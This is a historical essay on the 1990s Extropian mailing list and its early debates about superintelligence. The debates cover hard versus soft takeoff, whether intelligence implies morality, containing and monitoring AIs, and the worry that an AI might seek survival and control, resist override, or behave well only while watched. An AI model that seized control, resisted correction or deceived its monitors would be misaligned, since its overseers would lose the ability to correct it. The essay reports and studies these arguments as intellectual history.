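# The Extropian, SL4 and transhumanist networks behind the early AI risk pioneers

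## Who are the supposed lone pioneers of AI risk, and what group did they come from?

Popular histories of the fear that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity usually begin with two people. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The other is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In these accounts, they saw the danger when almost nobody else did and spent the next twenty years trying to persuade others.

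The founder-centred account credits the early concern about AI to one or two individuals, and publishers and news outlets repeat it with varying strength. One Penguin page for Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls him "the founder of the field of AI alignment research", which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Another Penguin page for the book, which lists Yudkowsky and Soares as joint authors, calls him only "a founding researcher" of that field. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky warns AI superintelligence will cause human extinction globally* (2025), wrote that people believe him to be among the first to warn about AI. A profile in the newspaper DT Next the same year presented him as the sole founder of his institute and described two decades of doomsday preaching in Silicon Valley.

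Yudkowsky grew up in Chicago, left school after the eighth grade and never went to college. His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is based in Berkeley, California. Bostrom received a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) until it closed in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a large readership. Before either man had an institute, both took part in discussions on the same email list, with a few hundred people who already regarded superhuman machines as an ordinary topic. According to the rival network account, the early concern came from that group.

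### Four terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death, limited intelligence and other human constraints. The philosopher Max More gave the word its modern sense in 1990. His definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers a class of "philosophies of life" that includes his own extropian outlook. The distinction between transhumanism and extropianism matters because many transhumanists disliked the Extropians' politics.

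The singularity is a predicted break in history caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge began speaking about it in the 1980s. In his first article on it, published in 1993, he expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. When pressed to be exact in 1998, Vinge reduced the idea to two statements: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and once it exists, progress will become harder to understand than any past advance. Bostrom complained at the time that the word combined very fast progress, superhuman intelligence and an unpredictable future. He doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if the first two came true, since the makers of a superintelligence might choose its values and so have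 some idea of what it would do.

Neither of Vinge's statements makes the outcome good or bad. Vinge himself said that they left the form of the world afterwards entirely open.

A seed AI is a hypothetical AI that can repeatedly improve its own design. The idea is that a program good at designing programs could write a better version of itself, which could then do the same, so that a modest program might eventually lead to one far above human ability. Yudkowsky was using the term by September 1998. In a message to the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he said his picture of a seed AI was detailed but conceded that it would be "totally irrelevant" if the singularity came through enhanced human brains instead.

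Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A world in which people survive but can never again achieve much would also count. Roughly speaking, many people in the group believed in seed AI and expected a singularity within decades, but saw no existential risk in it.

### The Extropians

The group began with a magazine. Max More, originally Max O'Connor, came from Bristol and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. According to The Observer (1995), he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, which stores its dead members' bodies at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They used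 the word "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, to stand for what they wanted: longer lives, greater powers, expansion into space, and order that arises without planning. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes quotes More as saying he chose his new surname to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static".

The first issue of *Extropy* came out in late summer 1988, in 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes the contents as a wild mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration, uploading (moving a human mind into a computer) and alternative social systems. Goertzel credits the magazine with creating the social circle that led to the email list in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. Around 1990, More and Morrow set up a nonprofit, the Extropy Institute.

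The group was well organised for a subculture. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a leaflet he posted to the list, More asked American members for $30 a year, with $5 off for students, and offered a newsletter called *Exponent*, cheaper entry to conferences and a form for tax-deductible donations. He called the institute a "networking organization" and listed artificial intelligence, longer life and moving off the planet among the projects it existed to help. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at its second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995. A third was due in San Jose in August 1997.

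More also wrote the group's creed. Version 2.6, which he posted to the list as *The Extropian Principles* (1996), has five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He set out his politics under the last heading, where he called the free market a system that "does not yet exist in a pure form" and hoped for a society of autonomous agents whose plans the economy would coordinate. He counted democracy, along with tribalism and feudalism, among the things society was leaving behind, and he rejected central control by experts. The ten books he recommended reading first included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, *Engines of Creation* by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

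The *Principles* gives little reason to expect early alarm about AI from this group. More told Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism, attacked environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions", and wrote that technological change "excites rather than frightens us". He also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but only if nobody stifled progress in the name of caution. The Extropians did supply the premise that superhuman AI was possible. Anyone arguing that it might be dangerous needed listeners who accepted that premise, and few groups did in the mid-1990s. Even so, More attributed belief in a coming singularity only to "some of us", and in the revised *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) he called extropianism one "brand" of transhumanist thinking among others.

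The same people turned up in several neighbouring circles, including cryonics and nanotechnology. The link to cryonics was there from the beginning, through More's membership of Alcor, which he later ran. The nanotechnology circle centred on the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that Drexler had co-founded to prepare for machines able to build things atom by atom. When More announced a reorganisation of the email list in May 1998, he added that he would be away from email for a few days because he was driving north to a Foresight meeting.

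The Extropians' interests perhaps overlapped most with cryptography. Members of the Cypherpunks, another email list, wanted to protect private life from governments by spreading encryption software, and several of the best known also wrote to the Extropian list. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, a newsletter by the long-time Extropian Giulio Prisco, credits the experts Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai with the technical depth of the list's discussions of encryption. All three worked on forerunners of Bitcoin. Finney later received the first Bitcoin transaction, and Alcor froze his body in August 2014. None of this concerns AI directly, but these people were used to working out what a technology would do decades before anybody had built it.

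### The email list, and what survives of it

Mailing lists in the 1990s were simple. To join the Extropians list, a person emailed the words "subscribe extropians" and an address to a program called Majordomo, which added the address to a file. Every subscriber then received whatever any subscriber sent to the list's address. People replied by quoting a few lines of an earlier message, each marked with an angle bracket, and writing their answer underneath. The software did not rank or score messages, so a teenager's arrived in the same way as a professor's. Subscribers who found someone tiresome could only skip his messages, filter them out or complain to whoever ran the list.

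Outsiders could not read the list for its first five years. Harvey Newstrom, a veteran of the list, recalled in 1999 that only paying members could join and that they could not copy postings to anyone else. According to Tim Freeman's *History/archive of list* (1996), though, members could forward a message with its writer's permission. Freeman thought one benefit of the rule was that people could speak their minds with some confidence that their employers would not hear of it. The drawback was that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost".

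Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely in those years. Tim May, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks, recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996) that for most of 1993 the Extropians wrote more messages a day than the Cypherpunks did. Members then began complaining about noise. The managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on how much one person could write, which May thought were worse than the noise itself. He and another prolific writer, Perry Metzger, had left by early 1994. The list's own statistics, which James Wilson forwarded as *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), show 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June of that year, about three a day. By January 1996, Tim May had heard secondhand that traffic was below one message a day.

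The public record starts with the list's move to a machine run by David McFadzean. On 25 July 1996 More told subscribers about the move and said that posts were now appearing in a public archive on the web. About a week later, in answer to the question *is there an archive for the extropians?*, he said that none existed for the first five years. Yudkowsky learned this in 1999 from Newstrom's message. In the thread *Nextropians* he compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria and called the missing messages source material for the schoolbooks of the future. More told him the same day to relax, saying that he himself had "practically all of it" since 1991 or 1992 and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. More's two statements are compatible if his 1996 answer meant a public archive. Either way, the early messages stayed private, and in 2006 Finney still described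 much of that discussion as lost.

Access was looser after 1996 but not fully open. In May 1998, More divided the list in two, with one list open to anyone, including "anti-Extropian" people, and the other for paying members who wanted to discuss strategy without debating first principles. By November 2000, after a run of personal attacks, an administrator was asking newcomers for a telephone number and a fixed address, according to a message in the thread *Extropians Mailing List: Approval Procedure*. The lists remained free and unmoderated.

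The surviving messages have recently become much easier to read. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on LessWrong (the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009), announced a searchable copy of about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, sorted by thread, author and subject. After readers pointed to a later archive, the site grew to about 256,000 messages over twenty years. The first 130,000 run from 1996 to 2003, or about fifty a day, so the list had recovered strongly from its low point. Nearly all the rest come from the list's successor, whose archive begins in October 2003, three years after Yudkowsky's institute began. The messages from mid-1996 to 2000 are the useful ones for finding out who was worried before there were institutes.

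At most about eight months are missing between the two archives, since Wei Dai's copy of the older one includes a message Dai sent on 11 February 2003. One reader of the LessWrong post overestimated this gap at about a year and a half. The more serious gap is at the beginning, from 1991 to July 1996. The printed magazine fills part of it, and scans of all 17 paper issues exist, but they contain finished articles rather than the arguments that led to them.

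Yudkowsky was writing to the list by November 1996, when he was seventeen and posted a message titled *Interim purpose*. The public archive was then four months old, and the five years of discussion before him do not survive in it. Anyone who reads the archive from the beginning therefore finds him almost at once, which may make him seem like an earlier participant than he was.

### The group in September 1998

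The most useful list of who belonged to this world comes from a discussion of Vinge's singularity that Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley and a regular on the Extropians mailing list, organized in the summer of 1998. Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much, and he wanted a more disciplined examination. In his announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, he wrote that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings and that 13 had answered. Vinge would reply to them, and then anyone on the Extropians list could join two weeks of open debate, starting on 6 September.

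Hanson later printed all 34 names, including his own, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The list includes More, Finney, Szabo, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec, along with people whose careers had little to do with extropianism, such as the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. I. J. Good, the British statistician who had described a self-improving machine in the 1960s, also received an invitation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are just two of the names, which appear in alphabetical order. Bostrom was 25 and still a doctoral student, and Yudkowsky turned 19 during the discussion.

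An invitation shows that Hanson thought a person worth asking, not that the person was a member, and 21 of the 34 sent no comment. Even those who commented may not have been subscribers. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson explained that for those two weeks Vinge and the commentators would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, which regular readers of the list would not have needed. People also took part freely without an invitation. John Clark, a subscriber who is not among the 34, argued with Hanson about how fast discoveries might come.

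Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both invited to discuss Vinge's singularity concept. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments, including Bostrom's but none by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky posted in the open debate, where he told Hanson that he cared less about Vinge's concept than about what was actually going to happen to the Earth.

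Rosters compiled long afterwards are weaker evidence than any of this. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *A double feature on the extropians* (2023), names Minsky among the prominent members. The Wikipedia list copied in the LessWrong post also includes Minsky, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. Minsky spoke at a conference and Hanson invited him, but neither fact shows that he read the mailing list or took part in its arguments about AI. Prisco remembers that Assange mostly read without writing and occasionally joined in.

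Lists of who belonged to these networks are sometimes wrong. *The Subculture*, a chapter from a book on the prehistory of Bitcoin, counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the subscribers to *Extropy*, but he died in February 1988, about six months before the first issue. His son Carl is on Hanson's list, which may be where the confusion started. Such mistakes usually favour the more famous person, and an account of the network that relies on celebrities who weren't part of it has much the same fault as the lone-pioneer account it is meant to replace. The dependable evidence that someone belonged is a dated message with their name on it.

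### What "founder" can mean

Penguin calls Yudkowsky the founder of a field, which could mean that he had the ideas first, that he built the organisations in which people worked on them, or that he kept working on the problem after others had moved to something else. Each of these requires different evidence, and he could have a strong claim to one but not another.

Deciding who had an idea first depends on dated texts. Showing that Yudkowsky or Bostrom was first would require searching the magazine from 1988, the list from July 1996 and the work of older thinkers such as Good, and finding nothing earlier. A single clear message that predated them would disprove the claim. The missing five years make the claim harder still to prove, because a 1993 message stating the idea could be in More's private files without anyone outside knowing. Even a clear earlier statement, though, might be a passing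 remark rather than a worked-out argument.

The network offered a model for founding an organisation. On 1 September 1999, in a message titled *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how many people they started with, where their first money came from, how they found volunteers and what their charters looked like. He wrote that readers could guess why he was asking, but should not take it as a promise. The Singularity Institute was founded the following year. His questions suggest that he was new to this kind of work, but he knew to ask people who had been running a nonprofit on membership fees and donations for most of a decade.

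Persistence is the hardest of the three to judge, because the evidence is scattered and some of the work was not part of anyone's job. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows one member of the group from the Cypherpunks (1994 to 1996) to the Extropians (1997 to 2003), then to SL4, the list Yudkowsky started for discussing superintelligence (2002 to 2008), and on to LessWrong from 2009. Dai took part in the same conversation for more than 25 years, but he founded none of the institutes, and there is no reason for newspaper profiles of Yudkowsky to mention him.

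## What did the Extropians argue about dangerous AI before any institute existed?

By September 1996, two months into the surviving archive, Robin Hanson and Dan Clemmensen were arguing on the Extropians list over whether machine intelligence could set off runaway self-improvement. Hanson later organised the Vinge discussion, while Clemmensen is little remembered today.

In *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay last updated on 20 April, Clemmensen (1996) predicted that the first superhuman intelligence would be a partnership between people and software running across the internet. He thought a purely artificial mind would need breakthroughs that nobody had made, whereas a partnership needed only better software, a screen, a joystick and a microphone. Once the partnership was slightly more inventive than the cleverest human, it would rewrite its own programs and make the best use of every computer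 on the internet within a few hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and have them build machine tools to its designs, which Clemmensen thought would take three weeks at most. After that he expected nanotechnology and growth that no human could follow.

In the essay's section on dangers, Clemmensen wrote that the entity at the end of this process "has the potential to end all human life" and to destroy the Earth. Elsewhere he suggested that it might turn the Sun into a neutron star to get more computing power. He offered this as an example of how hard its actions would be to predict, and did not mention the effect on the Earth.

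Even so, he argued against delay. If the entity was going to be bad, waiting would probably not help, and if it was going to be good, people would die in the meantime whom it could have saved. The only other reason to wait was to design a good one on purpose, which he thought futile because either another group would finish first "while we are dithering" or the designers' efforts would make no difference to how it turned out. He gave no argument for the second claim, which would make careful design pointless even without rivals. Both claims came up again in the list's later arguments.

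Clemmensen believed he had lost the essay until the writer Damien Broderick, who had kept a copy, posted it to SL4 in January 2002.

### Hanson's case against a runaway

On 23 September 1996, in a thread called *Darwinian Extropy*, Clemmensen wrote to the list that nobody understood human cognition well enough to redesign a brain, but engineers did understand computers. He argued that an intelligence that included a computer could therefore improve the computer, then use it to make further improvements.

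Hanson had offered the comparison of the world economy, which economists basically understand and can improve, but which does not explode because good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. Clemmensen replied that good changes in computing were clearly not hard to find, since computers' capabilities had doubled every eighteen months for thirty years. He regarded a company that used its own computers to design its next ones as a primitive precursor of the runaway.

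Hanson answered the same evening. He expected the doubling to continue but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. He argued that companies would hire far more researchers if extra ones made a large difference, and would pay a higher premium for intelligence if that did. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the main expense was "the grunge work of trying them out", the amount of which depended on the size of the world market for computers. He expected AIs and uploaded people to improve their own hardware and software and growth to speed up, but he saw no reason to expect "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

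Three weeks later the two were still arguing. Hanson pointed out that fifty years of computing had involved plenty of feedback and no "takeoff". Clemmensen answered that the internet had not yet reached critical mass, and that once it did "a single seed may precipitate a phase change". The seed, he said, might be an ordinary program, such as a package for displaying information. Hanson called this wishful thinking, because such programs had existed for some time without having that effect.

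### The doubling argument

Yudkowsky joined the dispute in November. He had written that the "Powers", as Vinge called superhuman minds in his fiction, were unlikely to stop at an intermediate level, because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter ones. Hanson replied that this depended on how quickly the task got harder. If the difficulty rose fast enough, smarter beings might take longer over each step than their predecessors.

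Yudkowsky answered on 16 November that computing power doubles every two years, but that once the researchers are minds running on computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computing power becomes infinite four years after such researchers reach human equivalence.

The four years come from a geometric series. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they get through their next two subjective years in one calendar year, and through the two after that in six months. The total is

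2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, computing power is 2ⁿ times its starting level and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024 and leave about a day and a half of the four years. Infinitely many more doublings would have to fit into that day and a half. (If the researchers sped up continuously instead of in jumps, the infinity would arrive sooner, after about 2.9 years.)

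Hanson replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that computing power doubles every two subjective years.

The calculation itself shows how much depends on Hanson's doubts. Suppose that each doubling takes *k* times as many subjective years as the one before it. Since the researchers also run twice as fast each time, each doubling takes *k*/2 times as many calendar years as the last. When *k* is less than 2, the series adds up to 4/(2 − *k*) years:

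| Growth in difficulty per doubling (*k*) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 2 | One doubling every two calendar years, indefinitely |
| More than 2 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

Yudkowsky had said that this process would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up", but his calculation assumes that designing computers never gets harder. Hanson's September point about grunge work is another objection, because faster thinking does not shorten the time a factory needs to make a chip. If each doubling required even one month of factory work, computing power could double at most once a month. That would still be extraordinarily fast, so the objection removes the infinity but does not show that the change would be slow enough for people to manage. Neither man asked in this exchange what the resulting minds would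 want.

### Snaps and bottlenecks

The argument about speed resumed in September 1998, during the open debate on Vinge's singularity. Hanson thought the real issue was timing, since most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected it to take a few years.

In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 8 September, Hanson drew three lessons from humanity's growth in intelligence. People make the easy improvements first, which offsets some of the advantage of getting smarter. The whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself. Most growth comes from many small gains. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of big, easy improvements when nothing before it had.

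Yudkowsky replied that the comparison failed because nature contained no minds that redesigned themselves. Evolution is a separate process from the brains it improves, whereas a seed AI improves itself. He expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". The AI would shoot ahead whenever a gain in intelligence made it efficient enough to achieve the next gain, and would otherwise stall until people adjusted the code or added computers.

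Yudkowsky's evidence was the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and the history of AI research, which he saw as a few large successes among many useless failures. One success was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that could invent its own rules of thumb. When Hanson asked what his estimates rested on, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He said he was not certain, and the design had not yet produced a working seed AI that could settle the question.

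People now call Yudkowsky's picture a hard takeoff and Hanson's a soft one. The two men returned to the subject in 2008 and later published a book on it, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### Would a superintelligence be good?

A sudden takeoff would matter much less if very intelligent machines were certain to behave well. Yudkowsky hoped they would be, and in December 1998 Bostrom challenged him.

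Yudkowsky had argued from the premise that nobody knows what is objectively right to the conclusion that people should bring about the singularity no matter what. On 4 December Bostrom rejected the premise, saying that everyone on the list knew, for example, that torturing innocent people for a little fun was wrong. He argued that if it was also good for people now alive to survive the singularity, then its timing mattered morally. He was fairly sure that delaying it by a year would be right if the delay dramatically raised everyone's chance of survival.

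He went further in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted two days later. He wrote that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad and still not care. He therefore wanted the makers of a superintelligence to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

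Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted programmers to make an AI that looked for correct moral answers, because any particular values they chose might be wrong or conflict with one another. He asked Bostrom to imagine an AI that valued human survival but had too rigid a definition of "human". It might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom, so that they never stopped screaming. He said he would prefer a quick death. He also considered it immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans.

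The screaming example is an early description of what can go wrong when an AI faithfully pursues a badly worded goal. Yudkowsky used it to argue against choosing an AI's goals at all. He therefore had to rely on the hope that moral truth exists and would motivate any mind clever enough to find it. He admitted that if minds did not converge on the correct answers, he had no idea where they would end up.

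Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms. He said its makers had to define a moral system that valued human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans, then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. On what would happen if they got it wrong, he wrote, "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought Yudkowsky's horror case unlikely, though, and suggested guarding against it with a clause that would let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other rules.

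Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. He said people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to survive. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

### Billy Brown's tool and Hanson's test

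Another member, Billy Brown, agreed with Yudkowsky that constraints would fail. Brown (1998) wrote on 7 December that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial limits on a self-modifying system of that complexity. He considered such a system extremely dangerous and asked why anyone should build one.

Brown suggested building a powerful tool instead. It would pursue one goal at a time and stop running once it had achieved that goal. It could not think about its own thinking, and although it could write and alter other programs, it could not rewrite itself while running. Brown expected such a system to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to be much quicker to build, so it might help people enhance their own minds in time to avoid an "AI takes over the world" scenario. One of the jobs he had in mind for it was writing better AIs. That would bring back self-improvement indirectly,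 although a person could at least decide whether to run each new version.

In an exchange he continued on 10 December, Hanson suggested creating many different AIs in contained environments and watching how they treated one another. The experimenters would repeatedly select the ones that behaved morally and release their successors into the world once the good behaviour seemed stable. Yudkowsky replied that any AI people could safely contain was not the kind they needed to worry about. He said he would rather have "three million lines of Asimov Laws written in COBOL", referring to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and an old business programming language.

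Hanson answered that great powers would develop from smaller ones, so people could try to make the small ones moral and hope their descendants inherited some of that morality. He said written laws had the same limitation, because people could only install them in small minds and hope the larger minds would not want to remove them. Today the usual objection to such a test is that a capable AI might behave well only because it knows people are watching. The part of Yudkowsky's answer that Hanson quoted is about containing the AI, not about whether it might be pretending to behave well.

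### Would good values last?

Bostrom and Brown returned to built-in values in February 1999, when a discussion of additions to a FAQ turned into one about "posthuman mind control". On 24 February Bostrom wrote that an AI should be free to think about morality and even able to change its fundamental values. He argued that this would do no harm because the AI would not want to change them. He was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference that its owner would not want to change. He thought an AI that began with respect for human rights could become incomprehensibly powerful and still have no wish to hurt anyone.

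Brown accepted part of this. He had objected mainly to the word "inviolable", and he thought it reasonable to give a few core ideas high priority. He suggested a milder wording, in which people would make sure AIs understood and respected human moral codes. Bostrom replied that understanding was not enough, because "the will must also be there".

The next day Brown explained why he expected the plan to fail. A robot that only follows orders can have simple safeguards, such as stopping when its bumper touches something. A robot told to paint a fence has to work out the steps for itself, so a rule against harming humans requires definitions of "harm" and "human" that a machine can apply. No definition will cover every case, and sometimes the robot will have to injure one person to save another.

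An AI as capable as a human would also choose its own goals and draw its own conclusions from its principles. Brown imagined one that began by believing it wrong to harm humans, extended this to all living things and decided that killing a cow was equivalent to murder. If it also believed in using force to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. He did not think this outcome likely, but he saw no reliable way to predict what a mind would conclude from its principles. A self-modifying AI would be even harder to predict, because it might replace the machinery it used to interpret its values. Its makers would be left with something like a written list of principles, and people cannot agree on how to interpret those.

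Bostrom thought the problem became easier again once an AI was superintelligent, because people could then state its values in ordinary language. To avoid cases like the cows, they could make it want to interpret all its values as its creators had intended. He also asked by what standard an AI would decide that its fundamental values needed changing. In another message that day, he answered that an agent judges proposed changes by the values it already has.

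Michael Lorrey, another member, suggested giving an AI a directive not to remove its own directives. Brown replied that he could imagine controlling a mind that stayed the same and was not much smarter than its controller, but he could not see how to design a control that would keep working however the mind changed.

Under Bostrom's argument, an AI with the right values has a reason to keep them. Brown worried mainly that its makers would fail to give it the right values, or that it would change how it applied them without deciding to change the values themselves. Bostrom answered on 28 February that he did not count new decision-making methods as a change in fundamental values. That definition does not make such a change safe. Giving an AI the desire to follow its makers' intentions has a similar difficulty, since the makers must install that desire correctly before the AI can use it to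 correct their other mistakes.

On 26 February, Brown wrote that an AI that lived thousands of times faster than people would change its values much faster too, but that its morality would grow out of human morality, and asked, "Now, isn't that as much as we have any right to expect?" Bostrom answered that this depended on the outcome, and that people had a right to expect more if selection produced selfish AIs that annihilated humanity and took its resources. He thought that confinement or close monitoring should be enough for AIs near the human level, and that the potential danger came only from much more intelligent ones.

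Yudkowsky disagreed about monitoring. He compared a person inspecting a half-developed seed AI to a blind man trying to understand a painting pixel by pixel. He also denied that fundamental values were stable, citing his own as an example. They had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to "do what is right". He thought only the last would survive for long in an AI. Bostrom replied that "do what is right" was close to "do what is the best thing to do", which he considered empty. Yudkowsky had promised not to let badly programmed AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity. Bostrom, who did not want superhuman AIs to wipe him out either, asked whether the promise covered them.

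They even disagreed about whether a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky suspected that goals were a peculiarity of human minds. Bostrom thought Yudkowsky was confusing goals with emotions, since a shrewd military commander may feel nothing but still has to know that he is trying to win.

### Den Otter and the case for uploading

The member who wrote as den Otter was more alarmed about AI than anyone else in these arguments. He was also openly selfish about it, which made him easy to dismiss.

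In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015 and gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI. He wanted to hurry the AI because he saw it as the way to escape these dangers. On 25 March den Otter replied that AI was the greater danger. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a superhuman mind would have everyone at its mercy. He considered any such mind other than oneself an unacceptable threat. He argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could upload and become superhuman himself, perhaps waiting on Mars until then.

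The Extropians already knew the idea that uploading might come before AI. Hanson's (1994) *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First* had predicted that uploaded people would copy themselves quickly and that wages would fall. Den Otter had much grander hopes for uploading.

Yudkowsky replied that if superhuman AIs turned out to be hostile, uploaded humans who became equally powerful would almost certainly be hostile too. In that case only the first person to upload could benefit, and he put den Otter's chance of being that person at one in six billion to begin with and one in a hundred at best. If superhuman minds were friendly, an AI would help everyone. He concluded that den Otter should want an AI as soon as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

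The argument depends on AIs and uploaded humans being either both hostile or both friendly. If an uploaded person kept human concerns that an AI never had, the conclusion would not follow. Den Otter could not easily make this objection, because he did not trust uploaded people either. In a reply to Lorrey, he wrote that even the kindest person might become a genocidal Power. Lorrey wanted to screen candidates with lie detectors and an oath of office, but den Otter thought the dangerous ones would pass. He proposed instead that a small group pool its money and upload simultaneously. Yudkowsky said he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust Elisson, the AI he was planning, more than himself.

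Brown doubted the Mars plan because he thought an industrial civilisation needed hundreds of thousands of specialists. Den Otter replied that a colony only had to survive for a couple of decades, until uploading became possible.

By January 2000 den Otter put the chance that superintelligences would kill everyone at "much greater than 50%", although he used 50% in debate because it was less controversial. He also pointed out that an AI that spared people could still torture them or strand them in a simulation.

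### The debate of March 2000

Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument on 12 March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* with a plan for a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. This superintelligence would let everyone upload their minds and do almost anything, but would stop them from harming one another. Yudkowsky also summarised den Otter's frequent objection that an AI would regard humans as threats, because any goal requires survival and humans might become rival superhuman minds. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's need to survive did not mean it needed to take everything.

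Den Otter answered the next day that it did, because a mind with more control over its surroundings has a better chance of survival. He called building such an AI "Russian roulette", worth trying only when everyone was about to die anyway. He also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI's motives were "a coinflip" and that it might wipe people out. But he argued that an AI whose goal was to protect humans would have no reason to destroy them. He conceded that an AI with a different aim, such as making shoes, might have a reason if humans got in its way. He had considered giving programmers a way to override the Sysop but decided against it because he thought the public anxiety caused by planning for an override would do more harm than leaving it out. "We'll just have to get it right the first time", he wrote, meaning a design that could tolerate flaws.

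Den Otter replied that an AI might lose its original instructions through a glitch or some unknown process in its development. Killing people could then be a useful step towards whatever goal had replaced those instructions. On 18 March he argued more generally that anything that wants to act must stay alive, that staying alive requires control, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control. He compared building a superintelligence to inviting superintelligent aliens to Earth. If people insisted on building one, he said, they should build between three and ten at once and let them act only by majority vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. He admitted that the superintelligences might start by trying to assassinate one another.

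Yudkowsky's main answer was that selfishness is a product of evolution. He wrote on 15 March that an AI would have no point of view of its own, and so no more reason to favour itself than to favour den Otter or a quark. Den Otter's argument doesn't depend on machines being proud or greedy, though Yudkowsky's answer is a good reply to anyone who imagines they will be. An AI whose only goal is to make shoes still has to keep running to make them, and Yudkowsky had already granted that survival "may be a ubiquitous subgoal".

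In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted, a member named John Grigg worried that AIs might turn against humanity only after decades or centuries, when people had come to trust them and had given them more and more power. Yudkowsky thought AIs would think so fast that the outcome would be decided within hours.

Yudkowsky still wanted AI soon. He wrote that there was "a significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out, but that humanity would have to face that chance eventually, and facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill everyone first. He hoped to persuade all the major Extropians by estimating at least a 30% chance that a Sysop would work and at most a 0.1% chance that any given person would succeed in uploading without one. The 0.1% assumes a group of a thousand people of whom only one can win. When den Otter asked about the 30%, Yudkowsky said that he had pulled it "out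 of thin air", and den Otter pointed out that the true figure could then be lower than 0.1%. Yudkowsky later abandoned his enthusiasm for building superintelligence, a change that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* calls radical.

### Later ideas and their earliest dates on the list

Several of these arguments now have standard names, two of which come from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence.

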